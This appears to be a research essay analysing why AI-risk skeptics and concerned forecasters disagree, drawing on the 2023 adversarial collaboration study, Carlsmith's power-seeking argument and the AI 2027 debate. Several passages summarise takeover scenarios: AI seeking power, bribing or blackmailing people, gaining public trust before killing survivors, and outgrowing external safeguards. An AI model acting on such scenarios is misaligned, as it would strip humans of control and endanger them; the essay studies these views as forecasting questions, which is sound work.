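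Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, also argues that opinions can polarize within a group or between groups without anyone being irrational. But these models don't justify a skeptic who says "I'll read the other side's essays, and I know I'll be even more skeptical afterwards", because that breaks the rule that a present estimate should equal the average of expected later ones. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, thinks that even this can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it isn't obvious how a rational person should respond to it. Most arguments about AI risk are ambiguous in this sense, but his defence requires giving up the rule.

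### Can different priors be reasonable?

In most of these cases, people disagree because of different priors, either about the disputed claim or about the sources and tests that bear on it. Scholars disagree about whether rational people can have different priors. Aumann cites the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Morris (1995) asked why economists should give everyone the same prior in most of their models when they readily accept that people have different tastes.

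Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks where people think their priors came from. If a man learned that he firmly believed fleas could sing only because an experimenter had altered his brain, he would have good reason to drop the belief. Hanson thinks people should consider the origins of their ordinary priors in the same way. He asks each person to imagine a time before they knew which prior their genes and upbringing would give them. What they would have believed then is their *pre-prior*. To be consistent, their actual prior should match their pre-prior after it is updated on which priors everyone received.

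Hanson illustrates this condition with two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite, and who blame their different priors. Suppose one of them accepts that their priors could just as easily have been swapped, whatever the size of the universe. Then she has no reason to prefer her own, and consistency requires the two priors to be the same. To go on disagreeing, she must believe that her prior came from a process that tracked the truth better than the one that produced his. Genetic differences don't support that belief, because whether someone inherits a tendency to optimism doesn't depend on whether the universe is infinite.

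For AI forecasters, temperament is therefore a poor reason to disagree. Someone who gives a low probability because they are cheerful by nature could justify it only if they thought cheerful people were more likely to be born when AI is safe. People can still disagree under Hanson's argument, because he doesn't require them to share a pre-prior and they may differ about where good judgment comes from. His argument also applies only to priors, so people can disagree because they have different information. A skeptic who has watched many predictions of doom fail has different evidence from a programmer who has watched AI systems behave in ways nobody intended, though each could, in principle, share that evidence with the other.

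Philosophers approach the same problem through the idea of an *epistemic peer*, someone equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. David Christensen imagines two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. If both are usually equally reliable, neither has any reason to favor their own answer. Adam Elga defends the general rule that people should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own. Thomas Kelly objects that this rule leaves out what the evidence supports. If only one friend did the sum correctly, she has better grounds for her answer. Kelly's view is hard to apply to AI because both sides believe they have judged the evidence correctly.

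Elga's rule would change the AI forecasters' estimates a lot, though it isn't clear exactly what the new estimates would be. The simple average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. If the two forecasters instead changed their odds by the same factor until they met, they would agree on 1.7%. Forecasters who were willing to compromise could therefore still disagree by a factor of six about where to settle.

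Elga also limits his rule for disputes such as the one over abortion, where opponents usually disagree about many related questions too. Each may therefore have grounds for thinking the other less reliable on the whole subject. AI forecasters similarly disagree about how AI systems acquire goals, how fast the economy could grow and how easily people could keep control of AI. A skeptic who thinks the other side is wrong about all of these has some reason not to treat its members as peers. This reasoning can easily become an excuse for ignoring anyone who disagrees enough, but it shows that distrust between the groups may be a *result* of their disagreement about AI.

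Different priors and different readings of the evidence may come from disagreements about AI, such as whether a dangerous system would show warning signs, or from something broader, such as distrust of long theoretical arguments. Either would leave forecasts almost unchanged after eight weeks of discussion, so we can't tell from the lack of movement which is responsible. A better test would be whether the same people also weigh evidence differently on subjects unrelated to AI.

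## Did eight weeks of argument change anyone's forecast?

The median forecasts barely moved in 2023, but 15 of the 22 participants changed their own forecasts, and most of them gave a reason. Their reasons are a better guide than the medians to what the two sides disagree about, because they show which facts and arguments had any effect.

### How the study worked

The study ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents agree on how to state and test their disagreement. For the skeptical group, Rosenberg and colleagues chose 11 people from the 2022 tournament who had given low forecasts, explained them well, and been good to work with. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

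The researchers recruited the 11 concerned forecasters mostly through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then looked more widely for AI safety specialists and for generalists who knew the subject. Several of the 11 also had strong public records in short-range forecasting. Three of the 11 were less worried than the researchers had expected; their initial forecasts were 10%, 9% and 4%.

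Most of the debate took place in writing, on a forum where moderators opened threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in when the tone turned combative. Moderators also ran about 35 one-hour video calls between pairs from opposite sides. On each call, each person had to summarise the other's views, and then the pair looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's forecast of catastrophe. Participants and researchers suggested about 250 possible cruxes.

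A thread about how quickly AI might speed up its own development illustrates the quality of the debate. Kim, a skeptic (all names are aliases), argued that many technologies help improve themselves without their progress accelerating out of control. Trucks deliver truck parts, and computers help engineers design better computers. Kim also said that AI companies could already hire far more clever people than they do, so artificial researchers that cost about as much as human ones might not make much difference. Xander, from the concerned side, replied that good researchers are hard to find and slow to train, whereas GPT-4 had already written long programs for a dollar or two. Kim answered that Google had plenty of money for more researchers and chose not to hire them. Another skeptic, Dean, said that data centers take a lot of time and money to build. The forecasters responded to each other's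 points, but no evidence available in May 2023 would have settled the question.

The researchers paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Part of the difference came from the essays and expert sessions on AI risk that the researchers arranged for the skeptics. The researchers describe no similar program presenting the skeptical case to the concerned participants.

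### What happened to the numbers

The table gives each group's forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

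The final individual forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues list for the concerned group average 23.4%, slightly less than the mean they published.

In a group of 11, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, and in both groups it moved because one person changed their forecast. One concerned participant ranked sixth at both the start and the end, with forecasts of 25% and then 20%. If that person had not changed their forecast, the median would have stayed at 25%. The skeptics' median rose only because one of them went from 0.1% to 0.12%.

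The gap between the two groups' median forecasts shrank by about five percentage points, and the ratio of their odds fell from 333 to 208. At that rate, the groups would need many more such projects to agree.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, five kept them and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised theirs, four lowered them, one made no change and one only corrected a typo. More skeptics than concerned participants changed their forecasts, and they tended to change them by larger factors. But the skeptics moved in both directions, so their changes largely cancelled out. Their mean fell while their median rose because the mean depends mostly on the highest forecasts, and the two skeptics with the highest forecasts lowered them from 3% to 2% and from 1.5% to 1%.

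The two groups' forecasts never overlapped, but by the end the highest skeptic, at 2%, was close to the lowest concerned participant, at 2.4%. Two other skeptics finished at one in a million, so some skeptics were much further from each other, as a ratio, than the highest skeptic was from the concerned group.

### Why concerned participants became less worried

Here are the six who lowered their forecasts.

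| Before | After | Fall in points | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 30 | The public and leading figures were taking the risk more seriously |
| 65% | 55% | 10 | AI might take control without killing everyone |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | 5.4 | Early humans' effect on other human species looked less deadly |
| 25% | 20% | 5 | The reaction to AI risk had been more serious than expected |
| 21% | 18% | 3 | Regulation now seemed likely to reduce the risk |
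| 4% | 2.4% | 1.6 | None |

The three people who cited the public or government reaction to AI account for 38 of the 55 points in total falls, or about 70%, and one of them is the person whose change moved the median. Most of the movement on the concerned side therefore seems to have come from events outside the study. However, the participant who dropped to 30% said the public reaction was only part of the reason. Reflection also contributed, since the participant who dropped to 18% credited thinking harder about regulation, which had been missing from the original forecast.

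These three moved toward a view the skeptics already held. In a survey at the end of the study, some skeptics said they disagreed with the concerned group mainly about society's response to AI, because they thought people would defend themselves better than that group expected. No concerned participant named policy as the main disagreement. On this point, the news of April and May did more to bring the sides together than the skeptics' arguments had.

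When the researchers asked how particular policies would affect their forecasts, concerned participants often predicted little change. But several changed their forecasts when governments and the public began to pay attention to AI. People may be poor judges of what would change their minds, so any study that relies on asking them should be treated with caution.

After the forum discussions, the participant who went from 65% to 55% gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans survive, perhaps because the AI keeps them alive for trade with distant aliens. The study did not count such outcomes as catastrophes, so the forecast fell even though the participant had not become less worried about AI.

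Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, a question that didn't depend on what happened to the last few survivors. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptical group's was 1%. The groups were closer than on existential catastrophe, but still very far apart.

The fall from 22.9% to 17.5% is the most interesting one for the argument about AI facts. This participant had started from a *reference class*, a set of past cases used to set an initial probability. The cases were the other human species that lived alongside *Homo sapiens*, whose fate suggested what might happen to people once something more intelligent appeared. The participant then came across evidence that the fate of those species was less bleak than it had seemed, and lowered the forecast in response. At least one person's view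 of AI risk therefore depended partly on facts that have nothing to do with AI.

### Why skeptics moved in both directions

One skeptic's forecast rose from 0.4% to 1.1%, the largest increase in percentage points in that group. This skeptic had begun to worry about a period in which AI systems have growing control over people but are not yet clearly superior to them. They compared it to the "Thucydides Trap", the theory that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace an established one. The skeptic also now thought it more likely that an AI would have no connection with human ways of thinking.

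The largest proportional increase was a hundredfold, by one skeptic who went from 0.000001% to 0.0001%. On a call, the skeptic estimated a roughly 50% chance that the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. A forecaster who expects almost any revision to be upward should already have a higher forecast, so the skeptic multiplied theirs by ten. They then multiplied it by ten again, with "frankly very little in the way of logic". Few people in the study changed their odds by so large a factor, but the change doesn't show up in the group's averages.

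Some skeptics moved toward the other side and then drifted back. The skeptic who started at 3% became more worried after a discussion of instrumental convergence, and after learning that someone else in the discussion put the risk much higher than expected. After the study formally ended, the same skeptic reviewed the sequence of events that a catastrophe would require, decided that new regulation might halt AI development, and finished at 2%. The prospect of regulation had also lowered the concerned participants' forecasts, so it narrowed the gap less than it would have if only they had responded to it.

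Other changes had more to do with the question than with AI. One skeptic raised a forecast from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly after realising that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction came later, and partly after learning how worried some AI developers were, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The skeptic then worked out that an economy small enough to meet the definition would mean the deaths of about 85% of the population, and lowered the forecast to 0.2%.

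The skeptic who went from 0.2% to 0.1% had answered a series of questions that implied a figure about a hundred times lower than 0.2%, but only halved the forecast. This participant had originally chosen 0.2% as a hedge, because 2100 is so far away and because they disliked forecasting 0%. The skeptic who doubled a forecast because most people's were higher had earlier cut it without explanation, and still finished at a fifth of the starting figure. Some of these very low numbers are evidently little more than ways of writing "very unlikely", so small changes in them don't mean much.

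### Had the two sides understood each other?

After the 2022 tournament, several readers suspected that the groups had failed to agree because they had never properly considered each other's arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Damien Laird recalled in a post-mortem that the teams wrote fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on.

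If this were the main explanation, the two sides should have moved closer together once they had more time, a single topic and better-informed opponents, all of which the 2023 study gave them. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues tested participants' understanding more directly by asking them for the three best arguments on each side. They could then compare the arguments each group gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for it.

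The table lists the main arguments the researchers found in each side's own answers and shows whether each one also appears in their list of the other side's summaries.

| Argument | Made by | In the other side's summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100 | Skeptics | Yes |
| Killing everyone is very hard | Skeptics | Yes |
| Theory deserves limited weight without real examples | Skeptics | Yes |
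| People will probably find ways to control AI | Skeptics | Yes |
| There is too little evidence that AI would want to harm people on a large scale | Skeptics | No |
| 2100 is too soon for AI this dangerous | Skeptics | No |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to such a new technology | Concerned | Yes |
| AI is improving quickly | Concerned | Yes |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Concerned | Yes |
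| Nobody yet knows how to give advanced AI the right goals | Concerned | Yes |
| Developers have incentives to be careless | Concerned | Yes |
| Many things would have to go right for humanity to survive | Concerned | No |

Nine of the twelve match, which is a good result for groups that disagree this much. One skeptic, Blake, wrote as an exasperated opponent, complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" toward instrumental convergence.

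The missing argument in the last row could matter a great deal, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the study. Teshi, a concerned participant, had explained during the debate that skeptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list the things that must go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five such things, each with a 50% chance of going right, independent of the others. The chance of catastrophe is about 3% if all five must go wrong to cause it, but about 97% if all five must go right to prevent it. A skeptic who had missed this would know most of the other side's arguments without knowing how they led to such a high forecast. But the omission may matter less than it seems, because Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who gave this answer in the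 survey.

The skeptics also said, much more often than the concerned participants, that one of the best arguments for concern was that people should take precautions against an extreme danger even if it is unlikely. This is a good reason to spend money on AI safety but not to raise a forecast, so a skeptic could find it completely convincing and stay at 0.1%.

Listing an opponent's arguments is a fairly easy test of understanding. Most students can summarise a philosopher whose position seems absurd to them, and some of them see the point a few years later. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. They didn't ask participants directly whether the other side had understood them, and some participants complained in their comments that it hadn't.

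The researchers did ask how satisfied participants were with the other group in general. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. People can enjoy an argument without understanding it, so these figures mainly show that hostility didn't ruin the debate. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the evidence against misunderstanding as both "moderate" and "strong", but "moderate" is therefore better supported. The summaries make it unlikely that participants simply failed to listen, but they can't show that each side appreciated the strength of the other's case.

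### The limits of the study

The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the study provides little evidence about how argument affects people with intermediate views. Anyone the 2022 debate had persuaded probably also would not have qualified for the skeptical group.

This affects what we can conclude from the skeptics' resistance. Another reader of the Institute's summary argued that failing to move a group of clever people with good forecasting records is an extremely strong sign that a case isn't good enough. The reader would have felt quite different if the skeptics had all gone up to 1% or 2%. The argument has some merit, since the researchers had looked for collaborative people and had presented the case for concern to them at length. But we should expect disappointing results from trying a case only on people it has already failed to persuade, and those results would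 tell us little about how everyone else would respond.

The concerned participants spent less than half as much time on the project as the skeptics did, and the researchers gave them less to read. This weakens the evidence from their resistance, which would otherwise be more telling than the skeptics' because their forecasts had more room to move. A fairer test of the skeptical case would have required as much time and reading from them as from the skeptics.

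The study also had no comparison group of similar people who made forecasts in April and again at the end of May without debating in between, so we can't tell how much of the fall in the concerned group's forecasts would have happened anyway. AI was constantly in the news that spring, which could have changed people's forecasts. People who give unusually high or low estimates also tend to give less extreme ones the next time.

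Two months may be too short. Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether a longer project would do better, perhaps with fewer participants, more background research and meetings in person. They also ask whether people who disagreed as strongly about another topic would behave the same way. If they did, the stalemate would be a fact about arguments in general, and we could learn little about AI from it.

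*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* offers a rough comparison. It surveyed scholars who had taken part in such collaborations, and about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, though they often came away with a more nuanced view of the problem. So lasting disagreement after a joint project is not unique to AI. But some of these scholars had run studies with their opponents and could say what they had learned from the results. The AI forecasters had little evidence beyond one another's arguments and the news, and most of the questions they wrote together will have no answer until 2030.

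## Could the split be a disagreement about the more distant future of AI?

Most of the gap would probably remain in 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to one of their best questions would, on average, close only about 5% of it. The two sides may therefore disagree about something broader than AI, as the researchers argue, or about AI developments that nobody will observe for decades.

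To explain the split by a disagreement about the more distant future, we would need to find later developments that one side considers more likely than the other does, but that both would react to similarly. Showing that the two sides expect different futures isn't enough, because forecasters who give different chances of catastrophe already expect different futures in that respect.

### Agreement over a thousand years

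At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues surveyed both groups about the long run. They defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of US economists. The concerned group's median chance of such AI by 2100 was 88% and the skeptics' was 90%, so the skeptics weren't counting on AI progress to stall.

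The researchers then asked about six bad outcomes taken together. Three were human extinction caused by people using AI for that purpose, by AI intentionally, or by accidents or side effects. The fourth was a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level. The last two were very low human well-being caused by people misusing AI, or by AI without anyone intending it. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that at least one of the six would occur.

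| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group put the risk at 40% and the skeptics at 30%. (The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40%, because each median can come from a different person.)

The groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045, the skeptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". James, a skeptic, said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He thought it would take a long time to build such an AI, more time for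 its goals to go wrong, and longer still for it to kill everyone.

These answers suggest that the two sides expect much the same danger at different times, but a closer look at the six outcomes makes that much less certain.

### What the groups were afraid of

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about each outcome separately, but only for the period before 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
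|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being that nobody intended | 1% | 2.5% |
| Very high well-being with powerful AI in use | 38% | 13.5% |
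| Powerful AI exists but isn't widely used | 4% | 20.4% |

If we add up the medians, which is only a rough guide, extinction accounts for about two-thirds of the harm that the concerned group expected by 2100 and less than 1% of the harm that the skeptics expected. The skeptics' largest single fear was misuse by people (the researchers' example was a global surveillance state), which the skeptics considered twice as likely as the concerned group did. So the similar totals over a thousand years may come from one group that fears extinction and another that mostly fears oppression and misery.

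The dates raise the same doubt. About half of the harm that the skeptics expected over the thousand years would come before 2200, roughly 250 years before their median date for AI displacing humans, so much of it probably doesn't involve AI taking control. The researchers didn't ask how likely extinction would be once AI had displaced humans. If the skeptics had given a high figure, we could conclude that they disagreed with the concerned group mainly about timing.

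Other answers do support the idea that the sides disagree about AI itself. The concerned group's probability of a world where powerful AI is in use and people are very happy, with average life satisfaction above 8 out of 10 in the median country (compared with 5.7 in 2020–2022), was almost three times the skeptics'. The skeptics' probability of a world where powerful AI exists but few people use it, perhaps because it costs too much or governments hold it back, was five times the concerned group's. General pessimism can't easily explain this pattern, because pessimists shouldn't be unusually hopeful about the best outcome. It is what we'd expect if the concerned group thought AI would change the world far more, for better or worse.

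### Four disputed claims

Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of the written argument about extinction concerned four claims.

The first is that AI will quickly go from roughly human ability to far greater ability in everything that matters. Skeptics replied that the remaining 5% of cognitive work might include essential tasks, just as self-driving cars can handle most roads but still struggle with unusual situations. They also expected robots to lag behind software, and businesses to take years to adopt what engineers had built. Some thought AI would run out of useful text to learn from, and two said they would reconsider if it could learn from sensory data as people do. On the concerned side, Ume thought developers could reach superhuman AI by cleverly combining existing methods, as long as computing power kept growing. Quentin didn't think an AI would need robots, since it could bribe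 or blackmail people into acting for it.

The second claim is that such systems will tend to acquire goals that lead them to kill people. Blake, a skeptic, pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes, but nobody has tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Stella, a concerned participant, argued that someone will eventually give a highly intelligent system a goal without limits. Other systems may be unable to stop it if they are safe only because their makers have restricted what they can do.

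The third claim is that an advanced AI could kill everyone. Gus, a skeptic, thought that an all-out nuclear war was highly likely to kill 60% of people but unlikely to kill 99.99%. Claire mentioned Iqaluit, a town of almost 10,000 people in the Canadian Arctic that can be reached only by air or sea. Ike estimated that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live by subsistence in rural areas. If they alone survived, too many people would be left for it to count as a population collapse, although their descendants would eventually have to rebuild a large economy.

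Concerned participants thought these examples understated what an AI could do with years to prepare. Pascal imagined one that first won the public's favor and helped build a world in which hardly anyone lived out of reach. Ume added that being unable to think of a method is little comfort against a much cleverer opponent.

This third dispute explains only part of the gap, because the groups were also far apart on whether AI would kill more than 60% of people, which wouldn't require killing the last survivors.

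The fourth claim is that society will respond too slowly or too weakly. James compared humanity to an immune system that reacts to early harm. He also said his forecast was low partly because other people's forecasts were high, since their worry made precautions more likely. He called this a "warning paradox". Riley, from the concerned side, replied that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems, and that the world had handled nuclear weapons and climate change badly. Riley also thought a company would accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe in exchange for a much larger chance of becoming rich, because it would keep the profits while everyone shared the danger.

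Disagreements about these claims are disagreements about facts, but not only facts about AI. The first two claims are about AI in the ordinary sense, but the third depends heavily on weapons, geography and human endurance, and the fourth on governments and companies. Someone who thinks people are fragile and governments incompetent will also give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, as the more worried participants in the 2022 tournament did.

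### When the same event is good news and bad news

Explosive economic growth, meaning a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak, looks like a later development that could explain the split. The concerned group's median probability of it happening by 2070 was 43%, compared with 2% for the skeptics. Even the lowest concerned forecast, 15%, was above the highest skeptical one, 11%. Explosive growth explained nearly all of the disagreement between the imaginary Alice and Bob because both thought it would make catastrophe very likely.

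The real participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Of the 22, ten said it would raise their forecast of catastrophe, eight said it would lower theirs, and four said it would make no difference. In the concerned group, five expected to become more worried and six less worried. The table shows two members of that group, and its last column follows from the other three.

| | Chance of explosive growth | Catastrophe with it | Catastrophe without it | Catastrophe overall |
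|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent | 35% | 60% | 13.9% | 30% |
| Stella | 52% | 1% | 19.8% | 10% |

Vincent reasoned that AI useful enough to transform the economy would have a lot in common with AI able to destroy the world. Stella noted that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. Growth that met the definition would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems, and she found it hard to see how a later system would escape that control. The gap between them would widen from 20 percentage points to 59 if the growth happened, but Stella would become the more worried of the two if it didn't.

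Vincent and Stella were on the same side, but they disagree about AI, specifically about whether control over one generation carries over to the next. Their example counts against any explanation that relies on one big development, since agreeing about growth would have pushed some participants further apart.

### Where superforecasters part company with Joe Carlsmith

A separate exercise shows more precisely where a skeptical forecast becomes low. In a 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk that AI systems would seek power and permanently take it from humanity by 2070. He divided the argument into six steps, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters to review the report and make their own estimates for the same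 steps, according to Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

The table compares his original figures with the superforecasters' combined ones from May 2023. The last two columns show the running product of the probabilities.

| Step | Carlsmith | Super-forecasters | Carlsmith so far | Super-forecasters so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that makes and follows plans | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
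| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| This grows until nearly all people permanently lose power | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

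The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps. They thought it more likely that the technology would arrive, that people would want it and that making it safe would be hard, so their cumulative probability after those steps was twice his. It then fell far below his, mostly at the fifth step, where his probability was eight times theirs. A trillion dollars of damage would be an unmistakable warning, so this step depends largely on whether people could still stop the systems after that. The disagreement here is again about how society would respond, but also about how powerful the systems would be by then.

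Carlsmith regards the last step as largely a matter of ethics. Two people could disagree about whether a future run by AI would be a disaster even if everyone lived comfortably, and no discovery about AI would settle it. That difference more than doubles his result relative to theirs. It doesn't affect the 2023 study in the same way, because that study defined existential catastrophe by population and output.

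The superforecasters' final figures are less precise than they look in the table. Their direct estimate for the whole argument was 1%, five times the product of their answers to the separate steps. The product may be too low because people judging a chain of steps don't always fully assume that the earlier ones have happened. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrived by 2070. Both the longer period and the assumption of AGI raise that figure, so it fits the idea that timing matters but can't show how much. According to a later summary of his report, *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, Carlsmith has since raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%.

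### "Normal technology" and AI 2027

The same question applies to two groups of writers who have spent a lot of time considering each other's views. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. Both appeared in April 2025.

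That July, members of the two teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) set out their shared views in a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. For example, they all thought it possible that AI would outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so that result would not prove either side right. But they acknowledged that they disagreed "wildly" about the long run.

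They also agreed about what would follow from "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if companies developed and deployed it within a decade, their own framework would have failed or stopped being useful. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed the statement had median arrival dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. This is close to a purely factual disagreement, because the two teams largely agree that strong AGI would matter but disagree about whether it will arrive soon.

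They disagree more about whether people could keep such systems under control. Narayanan and Kapoor think safeguards outside an AI can contain it even if its goals are wrong. *AI 2027* predicts that those safeguards will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

The teams make the disagreement sound deeper when they describe it separately. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, calls the biggest difference "paradigmatic". But the difference it describes is a prediction that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop that greatly increases its abilities. Because that prediction has a time frame, the disagreement is at least partly testable.

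In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a stronger argument that the disagreement involves more than prediction. They describe each view as a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence that reinforce one another. Their critic Scott Alexander considers self-improvement crucial, but they hardly discuss it because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the AI and can't be removed by a better design. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved.

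They also point out that the two sides disagree about things that are already observable, such as how fast AI is spreading through the economy. And they doubt that everyone will be able to tell whether AGI has been built, even afterwards, because the concept is so imprecise. If so, the disagreement won't necessarily be resolved with time.

### AI facts or a general outlook?

Most of these disputes have factual answers, even if nobody will know them for decades. The 2023 participants disagreed sharply about how quickly AI will improve, what goals it will acquire and whether people can contain it, all of which are AI facts in the broad sense.

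But the more distant future can't have caused the disagreement, because neither group has seen it. Both had access to much the same evidence in 2023, and something led them to expect different things from it. Their forecasts were closest on whether powerful AI would arrive, where recent progress gives some guidance, and furthest apart on whether it would then kill everyone, where there is no direct record. Without such a record, people have to rely on broader expectations about how quickly the world changes and how well it copes with danger. So a disagreement can be entirely about AI and still come from a general outlook.

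One call from the 2023 study shows how this might work. Wesley, a concerned participant, asked Blake whether he doubted that AI far more capable than people would arrive this century, or that it would be dangerous. Blake said he didn't discount either scenario. He thought current safeguards looked inadequate and didn't know whether better ones would come in time, yet he put the risk at about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for a huge number of possibilities nobody had thought of, a description Blake thought was perhaps fair. Wesley asked why nearly all of those possibilities should turn out well for humanity, but they ran out of time before Blake could answer.

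## Have the forecasts moved as AI has advanced since 2022?

Forecasters have learned far more about AI since 2022 than anyone could have learned from eight weeks of discussion in 2023. If the two camps disagreed about facts that have since become known, their forecasts should have moved, in ways that depend on which facts they disagreed about.

If skeptics gave low forecasts because they expected AI to improve slowly, rapid improvement should have made them more worried. If they instead distrusted long theoretical arguments, they could accept that powerful AI is coming sooner without changing their forecasts of catastrophe. But their forecasts could also stay the same because they disagree with the concerned camp about other AI facts, such as what goals AI systems acquire and whether people can control them. Skeptics can learn almost nothing about either from better exam scores, but they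 can learn more from an AI system that tries to escape its makers' control.

Progress in AI can reasonably change a forecast only slightly. The superforecasters who reviewed Joe Carlsmith's six-step argument in 2023 already gave an 80% chance that people could build highly capable AI by 2070 and a 90% chance that people would have strong incentives to do so. If they had become certain of both and kept their other four answers, the product of the six probabilities would have risen only from about 0.21% to 0.29%, because almost all of their doubt lay in the later steps.

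The 2023 participants also expected AI progress to have little effect on their views. Rosenberg and colleagues found that many measures of AI capability, and AI's near-term effects on the economy, were weak cruxes, though people often discuss them. The skeptics did expect to respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the questions from its 2022 tournament. Four were about AI's performance on tests. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. The fourth test was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome, as the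 institute reported it. The last column is the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each result favors the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of two to four. If the four results were independent, together they would favor it by a factor of about 65, but the same general advances in language models lie behind all of them, so the real factor is much smaller. It also applies only to the experts' view of progress, which could be right even if they are wrong about whether AI will kill people.

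The experts made larger mistakes than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

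In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did, but they were closer to the truth only about AI. This may just be because specialists expect a lot from their own field, since the climate experts and the AI experts were different people. It could also reflect a difference in outlook that goes beyond AI, but two climate technologies are very few to generalise from.

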